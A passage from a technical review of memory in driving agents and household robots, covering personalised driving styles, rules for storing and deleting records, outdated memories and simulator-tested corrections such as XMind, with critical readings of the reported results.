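GPT-5 proposed the three weights for each request and situation, and experts reviewed them. A request for aggressive driving raises b and the preferred speed. It also reduces the safety margin by lowering the minimum time to collision, the time before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed.

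The table gives closed-loop results from Bench2Drive. The researchers ended each route at the first collision.

| Model | Request | Successful routes | Average speed | Average gap | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Conservative | 65.6% | 7.21 m/s | 29.1 m | 238.8 |
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 65.8% | 7.66 m/s | 26.0 m | 247.6 |
| Drive My Way | Conservative | 71.6% | 6.18 m/s | 30.1 m | 237.1 |
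| Drive My Way | Neutral | 71.0% | 6.34 m/s | 27.6 m | 245.0 |
| Drive My Way | Aggressive | 67.4% | 7.72 m/s | 26.4 m | 281.6 |

Drive My Way responded much more strongly to requests than SimLingo did. Its efficiency score rose by 18.8% from the conservative request to the aggressive one, while SimLingo's rose by 3.7%. The aggressive request lowered Drive My Way's success rate by about four percentage points. The neutral request produced speeds close to those of the conservative one, so a user who asks for something in between may not get it.

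In a further test, which used emergency-braking scenarios, the model without any request averaged 8.06 metres a second with the profile of one driver, D1, and 4.61 with that of the more cautious D2. An aggressive request raised these speeds to 9.58 and 4.97. D2's speed with the request was still much lower than D1's without it, so the request modified the habit instead of replacing it. The combination of a fast habit and an aggressive request was also the riskiest, as D1's driving score fell from 95.1 to 84.0, while D2's fell only from 98.6 to 96.7.

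To check whether the model captured individual styles, Wang and colleagues grouped the drivers by their recorded driving and tested whether the model's driving fell into the right group. It did on 92% of test routes for two drivers from the training data and on 83% for two new drivers. Ten evaluators then compared the model's driving with each person's own and rated the similarity between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. A rival method that adjusts the balance between speed and comfort scored between 3.5 and 6.2.

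The ratings suggest that the styles are recognisable, though the test involved four drivers in a simulator. The evaluators rated similarity, not whether they would enjoy the ride, and the MAVERIC results show that these can differ. Matching a group's style is also easier than matching an individual's.

### Settings for a style or a road

Explicit settings are less flexible, but an engineer can read and test them. In *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) store aggressive, normal and conservative styles as settings for Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo's planner scores each possible manoeuvre by adding up weighted penalties for acceleration, jerk and deviation from the planned speed and position. Raising the penalty for jerk makes a lane change smoother but can make the car slower to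 respond. Each style also has its own limits on acceleration and braking.

A language model chooses the driving style from what the user says. To help with indirect requests, such as "I don't want to spill my coffee", the system retrieves the three most similar examples from a collection of labelled commands. In simulation, this improved the model's interpretation, especially of indirect requests. However, language models wrote the examples, so the system learns what people might generally mean by such a request rather than what this particular user means.

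A vehicle can store driving preferences by road as well as by person. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*, a trade report on a July 2025 launch by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, lists road-specific speed memory as a function of the company's new VLA model. If the user previously drove at 80 km/h on a stretch of road, the car can remember that preference, according to Li Auto. 42HOW describes no test of this claim.

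A memory of a driver's preferred speeds would be simple to build, with position as the key and speed as the record. Deciding which speeds to store is harder. A driver may have driven at 80 because of heavy rain, a slow lorry or roadworks. If the car stored that speed, it would repeat it on a clear day, even though the driver never preferred it.

### When an agent has the preference but ignores it

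Even a correct record doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tests this with a simulated household robot. The robot first receives complete instructions, such as which cup is the user's favourite and where to put it. It then gets the same task in a shorter form, such as "bring me my favourite cup", with a similar cup placed nearby as a distraction. For this second task, the robot has five records from the first stage. The experimenters made sure that these always included the ones it needed, so any failure to use a preference came after retrieval.

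| Model | Full instructions | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better, but the kinds of failure are still informative. The models handled single objects, such as a favourite cup, fairly well, but did much worse with routines involving several objects and places. They often fell back on common sense. One user liked to have toys on a bench at playtime, but the agent put them on a table in the TV room. In another case, the agent happened to guess correctly that an "afternoon refresh setup" meant a jug and a cup, which would look like successful recall if only successes were counted.

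Supplying more records made the results worse, even though the right one was still among them. Shortening the records didn't reliably help. On a smaller set of tasks, replacing full histories with summaries left GPT-4o's success rate at 83.3% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 63.3% to 43.3%. The full histories had also served as worked examples of the task.

A separate profile did help. It is a graph that links each user to objects, places and routines, and it keeps the steps of each routine in order. If the user wants the red mug added to the morning routine, the system adds one link. The robot also keeps its full histories, so it can look up the preference in the profile and the method in the history. All the models improved on both types of task, particularly on routines.

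A car could make the same mistake as the robot with the toys. In one example from Talk2Drive's log, a user said they were on the way to urgent care, then complained that the car had gone a little too fast. Common sense suggests driving faster on such a trip, but the complaint suggests that this user would prefer to go slower. A planner that relies on common sense would annoy them again next time.

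### Conflicting preferences, shared cars and changing tastes

Talk2Drive's rule of following the latest reaction works when a user has changed their mind, but works badly when the latest trip was unusual. If a parent asks for slow driving once because a baby is asleep, the car may also drive slowly on the parent's next commute. Storing the reason with the comment would help if the search also uses the reason.

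A gradual update, like ELMUR's blending of new and old vectors, would be less sensitive to one odd trip. Suppose the car stores a preferred gap of 2 seconds and gives each new trip a weight of 10%. One trip at 1.2 seconds then changes the stored gap only to 1.92. But if the user's preference has permanently changed to 1.2 seconds, the stored gap takes seven trips to move about halfway there. The designer has to choose between reacting quickly to real changes and ignoring exceptions, unless the car can ask the user whether the change is permanent.

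A shared car also has to determine whose preferences apply. Talk2Drive and its on-board successor keep a separate profile for each user, but this only helps if the car identifies the right person. Lang Xianpeng, who leads Li Auto's work on automated driving, told reporters that people drive differently when their family is with them, according to 42HOW. A profile tied only to the driver would miss this difference. One simple rule for a car with several known occupants would be to use the longest of their preferred gaps and the lowest of their preferred speeds. Nobody would then get a ride that felt too aggressive, although someone in a hurry might take over the driving. Combining profiles also makes access to them a privacy question, because one person's habits influence a ride that others can observe.

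Drivers' preferences also change as they get used to automation, have children or grow older. None of the driving experiments described here measured whether a stored style still suited its user months later. Such changes are particularly hard to track for systems such as MAVERIC, which learn from the person's own driving. Once the car does most of the driving, the system has little of the user's driving to observe, and it must not treat the car's past behaviour as the user's choice. Takeovers are one remaining source of evidence, and Bi and colleagues mention an earlier system that uses them to adjust its lane changes. But a driver may take over because of an emergency, such as a child running into the road, rather than because the car is driving too cautiously or too aggressively for their taste.

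## Which experiences should be written into memory, and which removed?

A takeover caused by a child in the road may be worth recording even if it reveals nothing about the driver's preferences. The car also produces thousands of records of ordinary driving, some of which contain mistakes or will soon be out of date. Xiong and colleagues tested rules for adding and deleting records on three agents. One answers questions about hospital patients by writing code, one identifies attacks on computer networks, and one is a simplified Agent-Driver, which stores driving scenes with the paths the car took.

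The driving agent started with 180 records of human driving from the nuScenes dataset and planned paths for 2,000 other scenes. For each scene, it retrieved the one record with the most similar key, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a path for the next three seconds. A path counted as a success if it averaged less than 2.5 metres from the human driver's path. Depending on the rule, the agent then stored the scene and its own path as a new record.

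### How one bad record leads to others

In all three agents, the more a retrieved situation resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with it. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property. An agent can therefore repeat past mistakes as well as successes.

Error propagation occurs when mistakes in old records carry over into new ones. For example, a record might contain a path that starts braking 3 metres too late before a junction. At a similar junction, the agent copies the path and adds another half a metre of error. If it stores the result, the memory holds two late-braking records for such junctions, and the next search is more likely to return one of them.

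To measure the effect of errors in the agent's stored paths, the researchers compared each storage rule with a version in which the retrieved records contained the human driver's path instead of the agent's. When the agent stored everything or used a weak filter, the gap in success between the two versions grew over time. With a strict filter the gap closed, and by the end the agent did slightly better with its own paths. Errors in the starting records also reduced success. When the researchers added random errors to the 180 human paths in those records, success fell rapidly within 500 scenes, even though the agent stored nothing new.

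The evidence for copying by the driving agent has a gap. The paper's appendix describes output similarity as a comparison with the human driver's path in the current scene, which would measure accuracy instead of copying. This description may be wrong, because the reported similarity was higher even when the agent stored everything and became less accurate as a result.

### Which new records to keep

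| Rule for adding records | Successful paths | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 40.53% | 180 |
| Add everything | 32.48% | 2,125 |
| Add paths that a language model approves | 37.03% | 1,161 |
| Add paths that pass a strict filter | 50.94% | 1,178 |

The two filters admitted almost the same number of records, so the difference of 14 percentage points comes from which records they admitted. The language model judged whether a path moved generally towards the goal, stayed on the drivable area and avoided collisions, and its instructions allowed small deviations. It approved 981 new paths, but only about 741 of the agent's 2,000 paths met the 2.5-metre standard for success. At least 240 of the approved paths, or about a quarter, were therefore failures by that standard. Some of them may still have been safe, since a car can safely stop a few metres earlier than a human driver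 would.

The strict filter compared each path with the known correct one, using the same 2.5-metre limit as the test. Xiong and colleagues used it to simulate a careful human evaluator. The 50.94% result therefore shows what the agent could achieve with a nearly perfect judge. Nobody has yet built such a judge for a car, which has no known correct path on the road. While a person is driving, the planner could run in the background and treat the person's path as the reference, but that person may drive badly. When the car drives itself, it has only indirect signs of quality, such as takeovers and hard braking, unless engineers replay the scene in a simulator.

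A weak filter can still help in other settings. The hospital agent answered 16.89% of questions correctly with a fixed memory, 31.35% with a weak filter and 38.86% with a strict one. The driving agent had less to gain from its own output because its starting records were already of human quality.

### Storing events or conclusions

A filter can also admit a sound record of a drive and reject the lesson that a model drew from it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) argues for keeping records and lessons separate. It describes how a faulty lesson influences what the agent does, and how a model that later reviews the record of those actions can draw the same lesson again. DiLu's corrected record, which treated a car 51 metres ahead as a reason to brake, could spread in this way. The agent brakes, nothing bad happens, and a model that later reviews the drive concludes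 that braking was right.

Deleting the original lesson leaves these later drives and lessons in memory. An engineer can trace them only if each record includes its provenance, which here means a note of what the agent had retrieved when it acted.

Wang and colleagues tested an alternative that stores only what happened and how it turned out. For a new task, the agent may generate advice from similar past tasks, which it discards afterwards. On simulated household tasks described in text, one model succeeded in 54.7% of cases when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it stored it. For a stronger model, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. These results support discarding advice, but they don't prove that stored lessons pass their errors on to later ones. In most settings, lessons descended from a suspect lesson were more often suspect themselves, but difficult tasks could have made both suspect.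 Discarded advice can also influence the agent through the stored events.

### Deleting by use and by usefulness

Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules. In both, f is the number of times the agent has retrieved a record.

Frequency rule: delete if f(now) − f(last check) ≤ α

Usefulness rule: delete if f(now) ≥ n and [u(1) + u(2) + … + u(f)] / f ≤ β

Here u(1) is a score for the agent's output the first time it used the record, u(2) for the second time, and so on. The driving agent applied the frequency rule every 300 decisions with α = 1, so it kept only records retrieved at least twice between checks. The usefulness rule used n = 5 and measured path error instead of a score, so the agent deleted a record if its average error exceeded 5 metres.

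In a hypothetical example, a stored record shows a car driving through a junction at a steady 10 metres a second on a green light. Agent-Driver's key contains the car's own motion, goal and recent path but no traffic lights, so the search also returns this record when the light is red. The agent has retrieved the record four times by decision 600 and six times in total by decision 900. The path errors were 1 and 2 metres at green lights, and 8, 9, 7 and 9 metres at red ones.

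- Frequency: 6 − 4 = 2, which is more than 1, so the record stays.
- Usefulness: (1 + 2 + 8 + 9 + 7 + 9) / 6 = 6 metres, which is more than 5, so the program deletes it.

The record is correct, but the search keeps matching it to the wrong scenes, a problem that Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. Deleting the record would prevent further bad matches, but it would also remove good advice for green lights. Adding the traffic light to the search key would prevent the bad matches and keep the advice.

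| Deletion rule | Success with strict filter | Records | Success with weak filter | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.94% | 1,178 | 37.03% | 1,161 |
| Frequency | 50.94% | 467 | 36.39% | 426 |
| Usefulness | 51.81% | 846 | 34.02% | 1,019 |
| Both | 49.81% | 323 | 35.63% | 372 |

With the strict filter, the usefulness rule raised success to 51.81% while keeping 846 records instead of 1,178. The gain is about 17 of the 2,000 scenes and could be chance, though the same rule helped the other two agents by about four percentage points each. The reduction in size is clearer, as the frequency rule removed 60% of the driving agent's records without lowering its success rate.

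With the weak filter, the usefulness rule lowered success to 34.02%. The same language model decided what to store and whether it had been useful, so it could keep bad records it had wrongly approved and delete good ones it had misjudged. The network agent fell even more, from 60.67% to 53.08%.

The paper's formula for using both rules multiplies the two tests, which would delete only records that fail both and so leave more records than either rule alone. But the memory was smallest when both rules were used, so the program probably deleted records that failed either test.

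Even when an agent's failures are scored accurately, its memory system can remove the wrong records. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a memory for language agents that prunes records involved in failures. On one long conversation in which the agent often made mistakes anyway, the system removed 43% of its records and ended up 19.5 percentage points below the baseline. The paper attributes this to the assumption that a record used in a failure must have caused it, which doesn't hold when the task is simply hard. Such a system might remove a driving agent's record about thick fog, because the agent retrieves it only when driving is difficult. A fairer test would compare the agent's errors with and without the record in similar fog.

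### When a true record becomes false

Some records are correct when the agent writes them but become wrong later, so no filter at the time of writing can catch them. For example, someone moves a toolbox, roadworks end, or a user who liked short gaps starts to prefer longer ones.

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested how dangerous outdated records can be. Their agents crossed a 64-square grid of safe ice and deadly holes. The memory described every square, but the researchers then changed some squares, which made about 14% of the records wrong. The agents could see the whole current grid as text, so they had the information they needed to ignore the outdated records.

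| What GPT-4o received besides the current grid | Runs that ended in a hole | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.0% | 28.8% |
| Outdated memory | 74.4% | 14.4% |
| Memory after one check of all records together | 66.0% | 16.0% |
| Memory after a check in batches of ten | 31.6% | 32.8% |

Models newer than GPT-4o handled outdated records better, but the records still raised their death rates in this test, from 8.0% to 12.0% for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 30.0% to 49.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.1 found most outdated records when it received the grid as text, but almost none when it received the same grid as an image.

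The grid world is far simpler than a street, and memory is of little use there because the agent can already see everything. A car benefits most from memory where its view is blocked, but there it can't check the record before relying on it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, adds that failing to see an object does not show that its record is wrong. If a van blocks the view of a road sign, the sign may still be there. The car should delete its record only after it has a clear view of the place and sees no sign.

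Once the car has good evidence of a change, it can treat the old record in several ways:

| Choice | Memory after roadworks end | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | "Mill Road is open" | No search can return the old claim | A single wrong observation erases a correct record |
| Date the record | "Mill Road was closed on 3 March" | The planner can take the record's age into account | The planner may ignore the date |
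| Keep both versions | "Closed on 3 March" and "open on 20 April" | The history remains available | The search may return only the older version |

*STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents detect that their memories have become invalid, gives an example of the last risk. A user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and the memory contained both facts. The model answered correctly when asked directly whether the user still lived in Seattle. But when the user asked for Seattle neighbourhood resources, the search ranked the old record first and the best record about Austin tenth, so the model began with advice about Seattle. A driver who changes jobs and then says "take my usual way to work" could run into the same problem.

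One solution is to keep the current state separate from the history, as EMem does for household objects. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot finds that a mug is no longer at place A but at place B. It updates the mug's current location but keeps the dated sighting at A. *HoloAgent-0* (2026) describes a similar robot memory, in which new camera and depth data replace the conflicting parts of the map, while a separate log keeps every command and its result. The robot also updates its memory when it moves an object or a user corrects it.

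Often only part of a record is outdated. *MemTransfer* (2026) tested simulated agents after a route they had learned was blocked. Success fell with every type of memory and with no memory of earlier runs, so part of the difficulty came from the obstacle itself. The paper suggests separating knowledge of where the goal is from knowledge of how to get there, so that after a road closure, for example, a car could discard the route but keep the address.

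A user's preference is harder to check, because no sensor can detect that it has changed. The car has to update its stored record of the preference gradually or ask the user.

### A robot that learns what to forget

A program can give each record an expiry date instead of waiting for evidence that the record is wrong or useless. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) built such a memory, H²-EMV, for the humanoid robot ARMAR-7. It helps the robot answer questions about its past, such as where it put someone's keys.

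The memory is a tree. Snapshots from the robot's sensors form the bottom level, with events above them, then goals such as fetching a plate, and then summaries of longer periods. Each entry, or node, expires at

expiry = end of the event + default lifetime × level factor

The default lifetime ranges from 15 minutes for raw observations to a day for goals. The level factor is 1 up to the goals and doubles with each level above them, so summaries last longer than details. When a node expires, a language model gives it a relevance score, α, and the program calculates

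new expiry = old expiry + α × default lifetime

Suppose the robot finished fetching the keys at 10:00 on Monday, and the goal's lifetime is one day. The node expires at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the robot reviews it that night. With α = 0, the robot forgets the details and keeps only the time span and the first line of the summary, which it uses when it revises summaries at higher levels. With α = 3, the node lasts until 10:00 on Friday. The model can also output "inf", which keeps the node indefinitely.

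The model bases its score on written rules that it learns from users. When a user asked which people the robot had met, it could remember only an unnamed human in the kitchen. The user said that this would have been important. Later, the robot answered that it had met Leonard in the kitchen on the afternoon of 23 December 2025. People can read and correct the rules, but the model may misinterpret feedback or delete a rule by mistake.

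To test whether the robot learned from feedback, Bärmann and colleagues joined parts of 20.5 hours of robot recordings into five long histories. They asked 50 questions about details that had already expired, told the robot after each question to remember that kind of detail, and later asked 50 similar questions. The percentages in brackets also include partly correct answers.

| Memory | First questions | Second questions | Size of the final tree | Tokens used to answer |
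|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting with learned rules | 12% (24%) | 20% (48%) | 232 nodes | 13,900 |
| Forgetting by age alone | 10% (24%) | 12% (20%) | 193 nodes | 16,300 |
| No forgetting | 36% (56%) | 22% (36%) | 460 nodes | 9,700 |

Feedback improved the robot's choice of what to keep. In the second round, the robot gave more answers that were at least partly correct than the version without forgetting did, with half as many nodes in memory. But across both rounds, only 16% of its answers were fully correct, compared with 29% without forgetting. According to the paper's summary, the system maintains accuracy while reducing memory by 45% and computing per question by 35%. The results on robot recordings don't support the claims about accuracy or computing, since fewer answers were fully correct and the smaller memory required more tokens.

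In the longest simulated histories, a plain list that kept every event gave fully correct answers to 72% of the second questions, compared with 20% for H²-EMV's tree. The list used 37,000 tokens and H²-EMV used 10,200. For a robot with a few weeks of history, searching the longer list may be better than forgetting. Over years of use, however, the list would outgrow the context window.

### Would a rare danger survive?

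A record of a child running out from between parked vans could be the most valuable one a car has, but the car may not need it again for a year. Suppose similar scenes occur at random, once a year on average, and the program checks the memory every month. Under the frequency rule with α = 1, the record survives a check only if the car retrieved it at least twice that month, so the chance of deletion at the first check is 99.7%. If a single retrieval were enough to save it, the chance would still be 92%.

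The usefulness rule could not delete the record until the car had retrieved it five times, which would take about five years. Using both rules would again risk deleting it early. Xiong and colleagues didn't test this problem directly. In one experiment, they sorted the driving scenes into three groups and presented one group after another, and success stayed close to its usual level. But no group came back later, so the test could not show whether the agent would need the records it had deleted. A success rate averaged over 2,000 scenes would also barely change if the agent failed in one rare emergency.

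A filter that admits only good paths to memory would reject the path a car's planner chose just before a near miss. To learn from the event, the car has to store it as a failure or with a corrected action, as DiLu does after a crash.

A designer could mark dangerous events as permanent, using something like the "inf" score in H²-EMV. However, that system instructs its model to forget anything that no rule protects, and users add rules mostly when they notice that something is missing. That works for lost keys, but the first sign that a car had forgotten a danger might be a collision, so its safety rules would have to be in place from the start.

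Protecting such a category also requires measuring its losses separately. In a medical example, *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) set a deletion threshold by limiting the loss of "never-forget" records, but averaged that loss over all records. Because never-forget records were rare, the average looked acceptable even though the threshold deleted 23.4% of them. A stricter criterion deleted 0.3% of them in a later test, but removed only 2.3% of the whole memory. A car's memory could have the same problem if its makers judged deletion by average driving performance.

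*Beyond Heuristics* (2025), which proposes treating memory management as a series of decisions under uncertainty, points out that deleting a record too early can do permanent harm, while the harm from storing too much may appear only much later. A car maker could reduce the risk from early deletion by moving records to an archive that the planner doesn't search but engineers can restore. It could also delete a record only when others in memory contain the same information. For example, a car with a thousand records of following traffic on a dry road can lose 900 of them with little effect, but it may have only one record of a child running out from between vans.

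## How can a stored lesson be tested, and when should it change a decision?

After a crash, DiLu has a language model write down what the car should have done, but the system doesn't check whether this would have worked. As a result, it stored needless advice to brake for a car 51 metres ahead. A simulator could have exposed the mistake by returning the car to the moment before the crash and letting it keep its lane and speed.

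A correct lesson can still be wrong for a later scene. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a record may be relevant to a task but unhelpful for a particular decision, and that using it doesn't guarantee better behaviour. An agent therefore needs a way to test its lessons and a rule for when to let them influence its decisions.

### Replaying the moments before a crash

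Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *XMind*, describe a driving agent that tests alternatives before it stores a lesson. The agent drives on a simulated motorway, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeatedly chooses whether to speed up, keep its speed, slow down, or move one lane left or right. A program saves the state of the simulation before each action. After a collision, it does the following:

1. It goes back through the saved states, starting with the one closest to the crash.
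2. At each state, it tries every available action under four traffic conditions. The first leaves the traffic unchanged, and the other three scale quantities that describe how the surrounding vehicles move.
3. After the action, a simple continuation policy drives the car until four seconds have passed. The program tries two such policies. One follows the vehicle ahead at a suitable distance, and the other always makes the choice with the least immediate risk.
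4. It stops at the latest state where at least one action can avoid a collision in all four conditions. This is the last saved moment from which the crash was avoidable, as far as the tests can show.

With five available actions, each state requires 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 short simulations. If no saved state passes, the program stores nothing. After a drive without a collision, it tests the moment of highest risk instead, if that risk reached at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

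To sort the actions, the program calculates the share of traffic conditions in which neither policy avoids a collision:

q(a) = 1 − [Rec(a, 1) + Rec(a, 2) + Rec(a, 3) + Rec(a, 4)] / 4

Rec(a, n) is 1 if at least one of the two policies avoids a collision after action a in condition n, and 0 if both collide. An action is recoverable if q is 0, dangerous if q is 0.5 or more, and uncertain in between. With four conditions, an action is uncertain if both policies collide in one condition, and dangerous if both collide in two or more.

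The following invented results are for the slow lorry with a faster car approaching in the left lane. There is no lane to the right.

| Action | Conditions in which both policies collide | q | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0 of 4 | 0 | Recoverable |
| Keep speed | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | Uncertain |
| Speed up | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | Dangerous |
| Move left | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | Dangerous |

The program stores a state only if it has at least one recoverable and one dangerous action, as this one does. It leaves out states where every action is recoverable, because the choice made no difference to safety in the tests, and states where none is, because the car could not use the record to decide what to do.

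Each record keeps the outcomes of all the actions, along with the scene, the action taken, the test settings and a preferred action. The preferred action is the recoverable one with the highest value of

progress − 0.5 × risk

Suppose keeping speed had also passed in all four conditions, with a progress score of 0.9 and a risk of 0.6. Its overall score would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Slowing down, with progress of 0.6 and a risk of 0.2, would score 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Keeping speed would then be the record's recommendation, even though slowing down had the lower risk.

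GPT-6 Astra also writes a reflection in the record, based on the event and the test results. The simulations show which actions avoided a collision, but they don't test the model's explanation of why. A reflection could give a wrong reason for a correct action, which might mislead the agent in a scene where the reason matters.

### What "recoverable" leaves out

Different policies can succeed in different traffic conditions. Suppose that after an action is tested in four conditions, the car-following policy avoids a collision only in conditions 1 and 2, and the risk-minimising policy only in conditions 3 and 4. The action has a q of 0 and counts as recoverable, although either policy alone would crash in half the conditions. On the road, the condition is unknown, and the language model makes the later decisions instead of either policy.

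The result also depends on how the simulated drivers respond. Guo and colleagues used Highway-env, an open-source simulator, but they don't name the model that controlled the other vehicles. According to Farama's *Behavior*, a page in the simulator's documentation, other vehicles use one rule for changing lanes and another, the Intelligent Driver Model, for acceleration:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d*/d)²]

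Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, and d the gap to the vehicle ahead. The desired gap, d*, grows with speed and with how fast the vehicle is approaching the one ahead. The constant a sets how strongly the driver accelerates, and δ sets how this changes near the desired speed. Farama lists this type of vehicle as the default for the simulator's motorway.

The formula responds to the current gap as if drivers noticed changes instantly, which can make a lane change look safer than it is. In the lorry example, the car in the left lane is 20 metres back and 8 metres a second faster. If our car moves left and holds its speed, a driver who reacts at once needs to brake at only 8² / (2 × 20) = 1.6 metres per second squared. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 8 metres left and must brake at 4 metres per second squared. Scaling the other vehicles' motion tests different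 traffic, but it doesn't simulate a distracted driver's delayed reaction.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tests predictions of what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had acted differently. It restricts these tests to traffic that follows predetermined behaviour, so researchers can replay the scene with the new action and check the prediction. They can't do this after a crash on a real road, because nobody can replay how the other drivers would have reacted.

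A lucky run could also make a bad correction look good. *CounterPlay* (2026), a method for training driving policies, reruns the original and the corrected drive from the same state with new random choices before accepting a correction. If the correction fails this check, the system discards every alternative found in that search. *CounterPlay* uses successful corrections to update the network's weights instead of storing them in an external memory.

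### Deciding before looking at memory

A planner that is always given old examples may follow one that fits the situation poorly, even when its own choice would have been reasonable. XMind's language model therefore decides first, using the current scene and the two previous ones. The program searches the memory only if a surrounding vehicle has a risk score of at least 0.5.

The search considers only records that match the current case in the type of road situation and the direction of the most dangerous vehicle. It ranks them by a weighted average of two similarities, one between the patterns of risk around the car and one between the written descriptions. On straight roads, it also considers each record's mirror image. In the lorry example, if the car approaching from behind has the highest risk score, the filter excludes records in which the main danger is a vehicle ahead.

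If the preferred action in the best record matches the model's decision, the car carries it out. If they differ, the model receives the record and decides again, and it can keep its original choice.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, the car is closing in on a vehicle ahead, and the model first decides to slow down. The best record shows a similar danger, with a risk of 0.91 compared with 0.95 in the present scene. There, moving right avoided a collision in all four conditions, while every other action led to a collision in all four. Given this evidence, the model moves right instead. That choice is safer only if the right lane is clear now, which the old record can't show.

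The rule compares the model's decision with the preferred action in the record and doesn't check whether the decision is dangerous. The model may therefore reconsider a safe choice because the preferred action makes more progress. The rule can also miss a mistake if the model chooses a bad action that the record lists as preferred.

A more serious gap is that XMind's rule, which keeps memory out of ordinary decisions, also prevents the car from using memory to anticipate dangers it can't see. The risk scores cover surrounding vehicles, so a child hidden between parked vans would not trigger a memory search, even if the car had a record of a similar event at the same place.

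*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes SimpleARM, a memory system in which the robot's model proposes its next subgoal before the system consults memory. The memory can change the proposal only if it holds compatible information and, where necessary, the current camera view confirms it. For example, if a record says that a cup is on the left, the robot may need to see the cup before acting on the record. This check would prevent some errors from outdated records, but it also prevents the robot from using an accurate record when something blocks its view.

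### How much the tests improved driving

Guo and colleagues compared XMind with earlier memory systems, all running on GPT-6 Astra. A drive counted as a success if the car made 30 decisions without a collision. The memories stayed fixed during the test.

| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Five lanes, lighter traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 70.0% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
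| RESPOND | 86.7% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| XMind | 93.3% | 90.0% | 83.3% |

XMind's average lead over RESPOND was 6.6 percentage points. The paper describes three rounds of 30 drives in each setting, which would make the lead six drives out of 90. But all the success rates in this comparison are multiples of 1/30, and averages over 90 drives would rarely all come out that way. The figures may come from only 30 drives per setting, with a lead of two drives in each setting.

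The strength of this evidence depends on the number of drives per setting. According to Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce an overall gap this large about 4% of the time with 90 drives per setting and about 29% of the time with 30. Both calculations treat the drives as independent.

XMind drove at about 40 km/h on average, roughly as fast as RESPOND and slower than DiLu. In the densest traffic, its successful drives came closer to a collision than RESPOND's, with an average minimum time to collision of 4.4 seconds compared with 5.7. These averages leave out failed drives, so XMind's may include some difficult situations in which RESPOND crashed.

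A separate test in the densest traffic removed parts of the system:

| Memory available to the model | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| Current scene only | 50.0% |
| Current and recent scenes | 66.7% |
| Recent scenes and past events, with untested corrections | 78.9% |
| Recent scenes and past events, with tested corrections | 83.3% |
| The same, with past events from matching traffic | 90.0% |

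Adding untested corrections raised the success rate by 12 percentage points over using recent scenes alone. Testing the corrections added another four points, or four drives out of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. The search method mattered at least as much as the testing. When the agent had tested corrections but searched by text alone, it succeeded in 73.3% of drives, fewer than with untested corrections and the full search. When it searched by risk pattern alone, it succeeded in 80.0%.

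Part of the benefit could also come from deciding twice, because the model gets another attempt and a longer prompt. A control in which the model decides twice without a useful record would separate this effect from the value of the memory.

Guo and colleagues also tested 30 simulator records on recorded traffic involving hard braking and vehicles cutting in. The agent chose an action at selected moments, and simulations estimated the risk that followed. On recordings from German motorways, the agent's actions reduced peak risk relative to the human driver's by 1.7% without the records and 3.6% with them. On a set from US roads, the reductions were 7.4% and 9.1%.

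On a third set, labelled "extreme", it fell from 2.0% to 1.8%. Memory prompted two lane changes there and once made the agent keep its speed instead of slowing down. The decline is tiny, but this set was meant to contain the hardest cases. The evaluation also used the same kind of simulation that produced the records, so an unrealistic assumption about other drivers could make both the advice and its score look better.

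XMind averaged about 3,100 input tokens and 180 output tokens per decision, compared with 1,000 and 50 for RESPOND. The paper doesn't report response times, which matter because the second decision comes when danger is near. If the car quickly approaches a very slow vehicle, the risk score reaches 0.5 only 4.5 seconds before a collision. The first decision, the search and the second decision would all have to fit into that time, with enough left to brake.

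### Learning when a correction is worth reusing

XMind uses memory according to a rule its designers fixed in advance, whereas *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) trains a small network to choose when a correction is worth using. Its agents write database queries, computer programs and mathematical proofs, which other programs can check, but they don't control vehicles or robots.

In one CounterMem example, an agent has to find people aged at least 18 but writes a query for ages above 18. After the query fails, CounterMem proposes up to four small edits and tests them on the same copy of the database. If including 18 improves the result, CounterMem stores the old and new age filters, the evidence, and a condition for reuse, such as "the question says at least". A later question about people strictly above 18 looks similar but doesn't meet the condition for reuse.

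For a new task, the language model first writes a draft. The system retrieves up to three suitable records, and the selector either chooses one or skips memory. During training, its reward is

reward = solved − 0.15 × checks − 0.25 × failed attempts − 0.02 × tokens / 10,000

"Solved" is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an agent solves a task on the first attempt with one check and 5,000 tokens, the total is 1 − 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.84. If it fails once, succeeds on the second attempt and uses 10,000 tokens, the total is 1 − 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.43. The selector can therefore learn to skip a record that would only waste effort.

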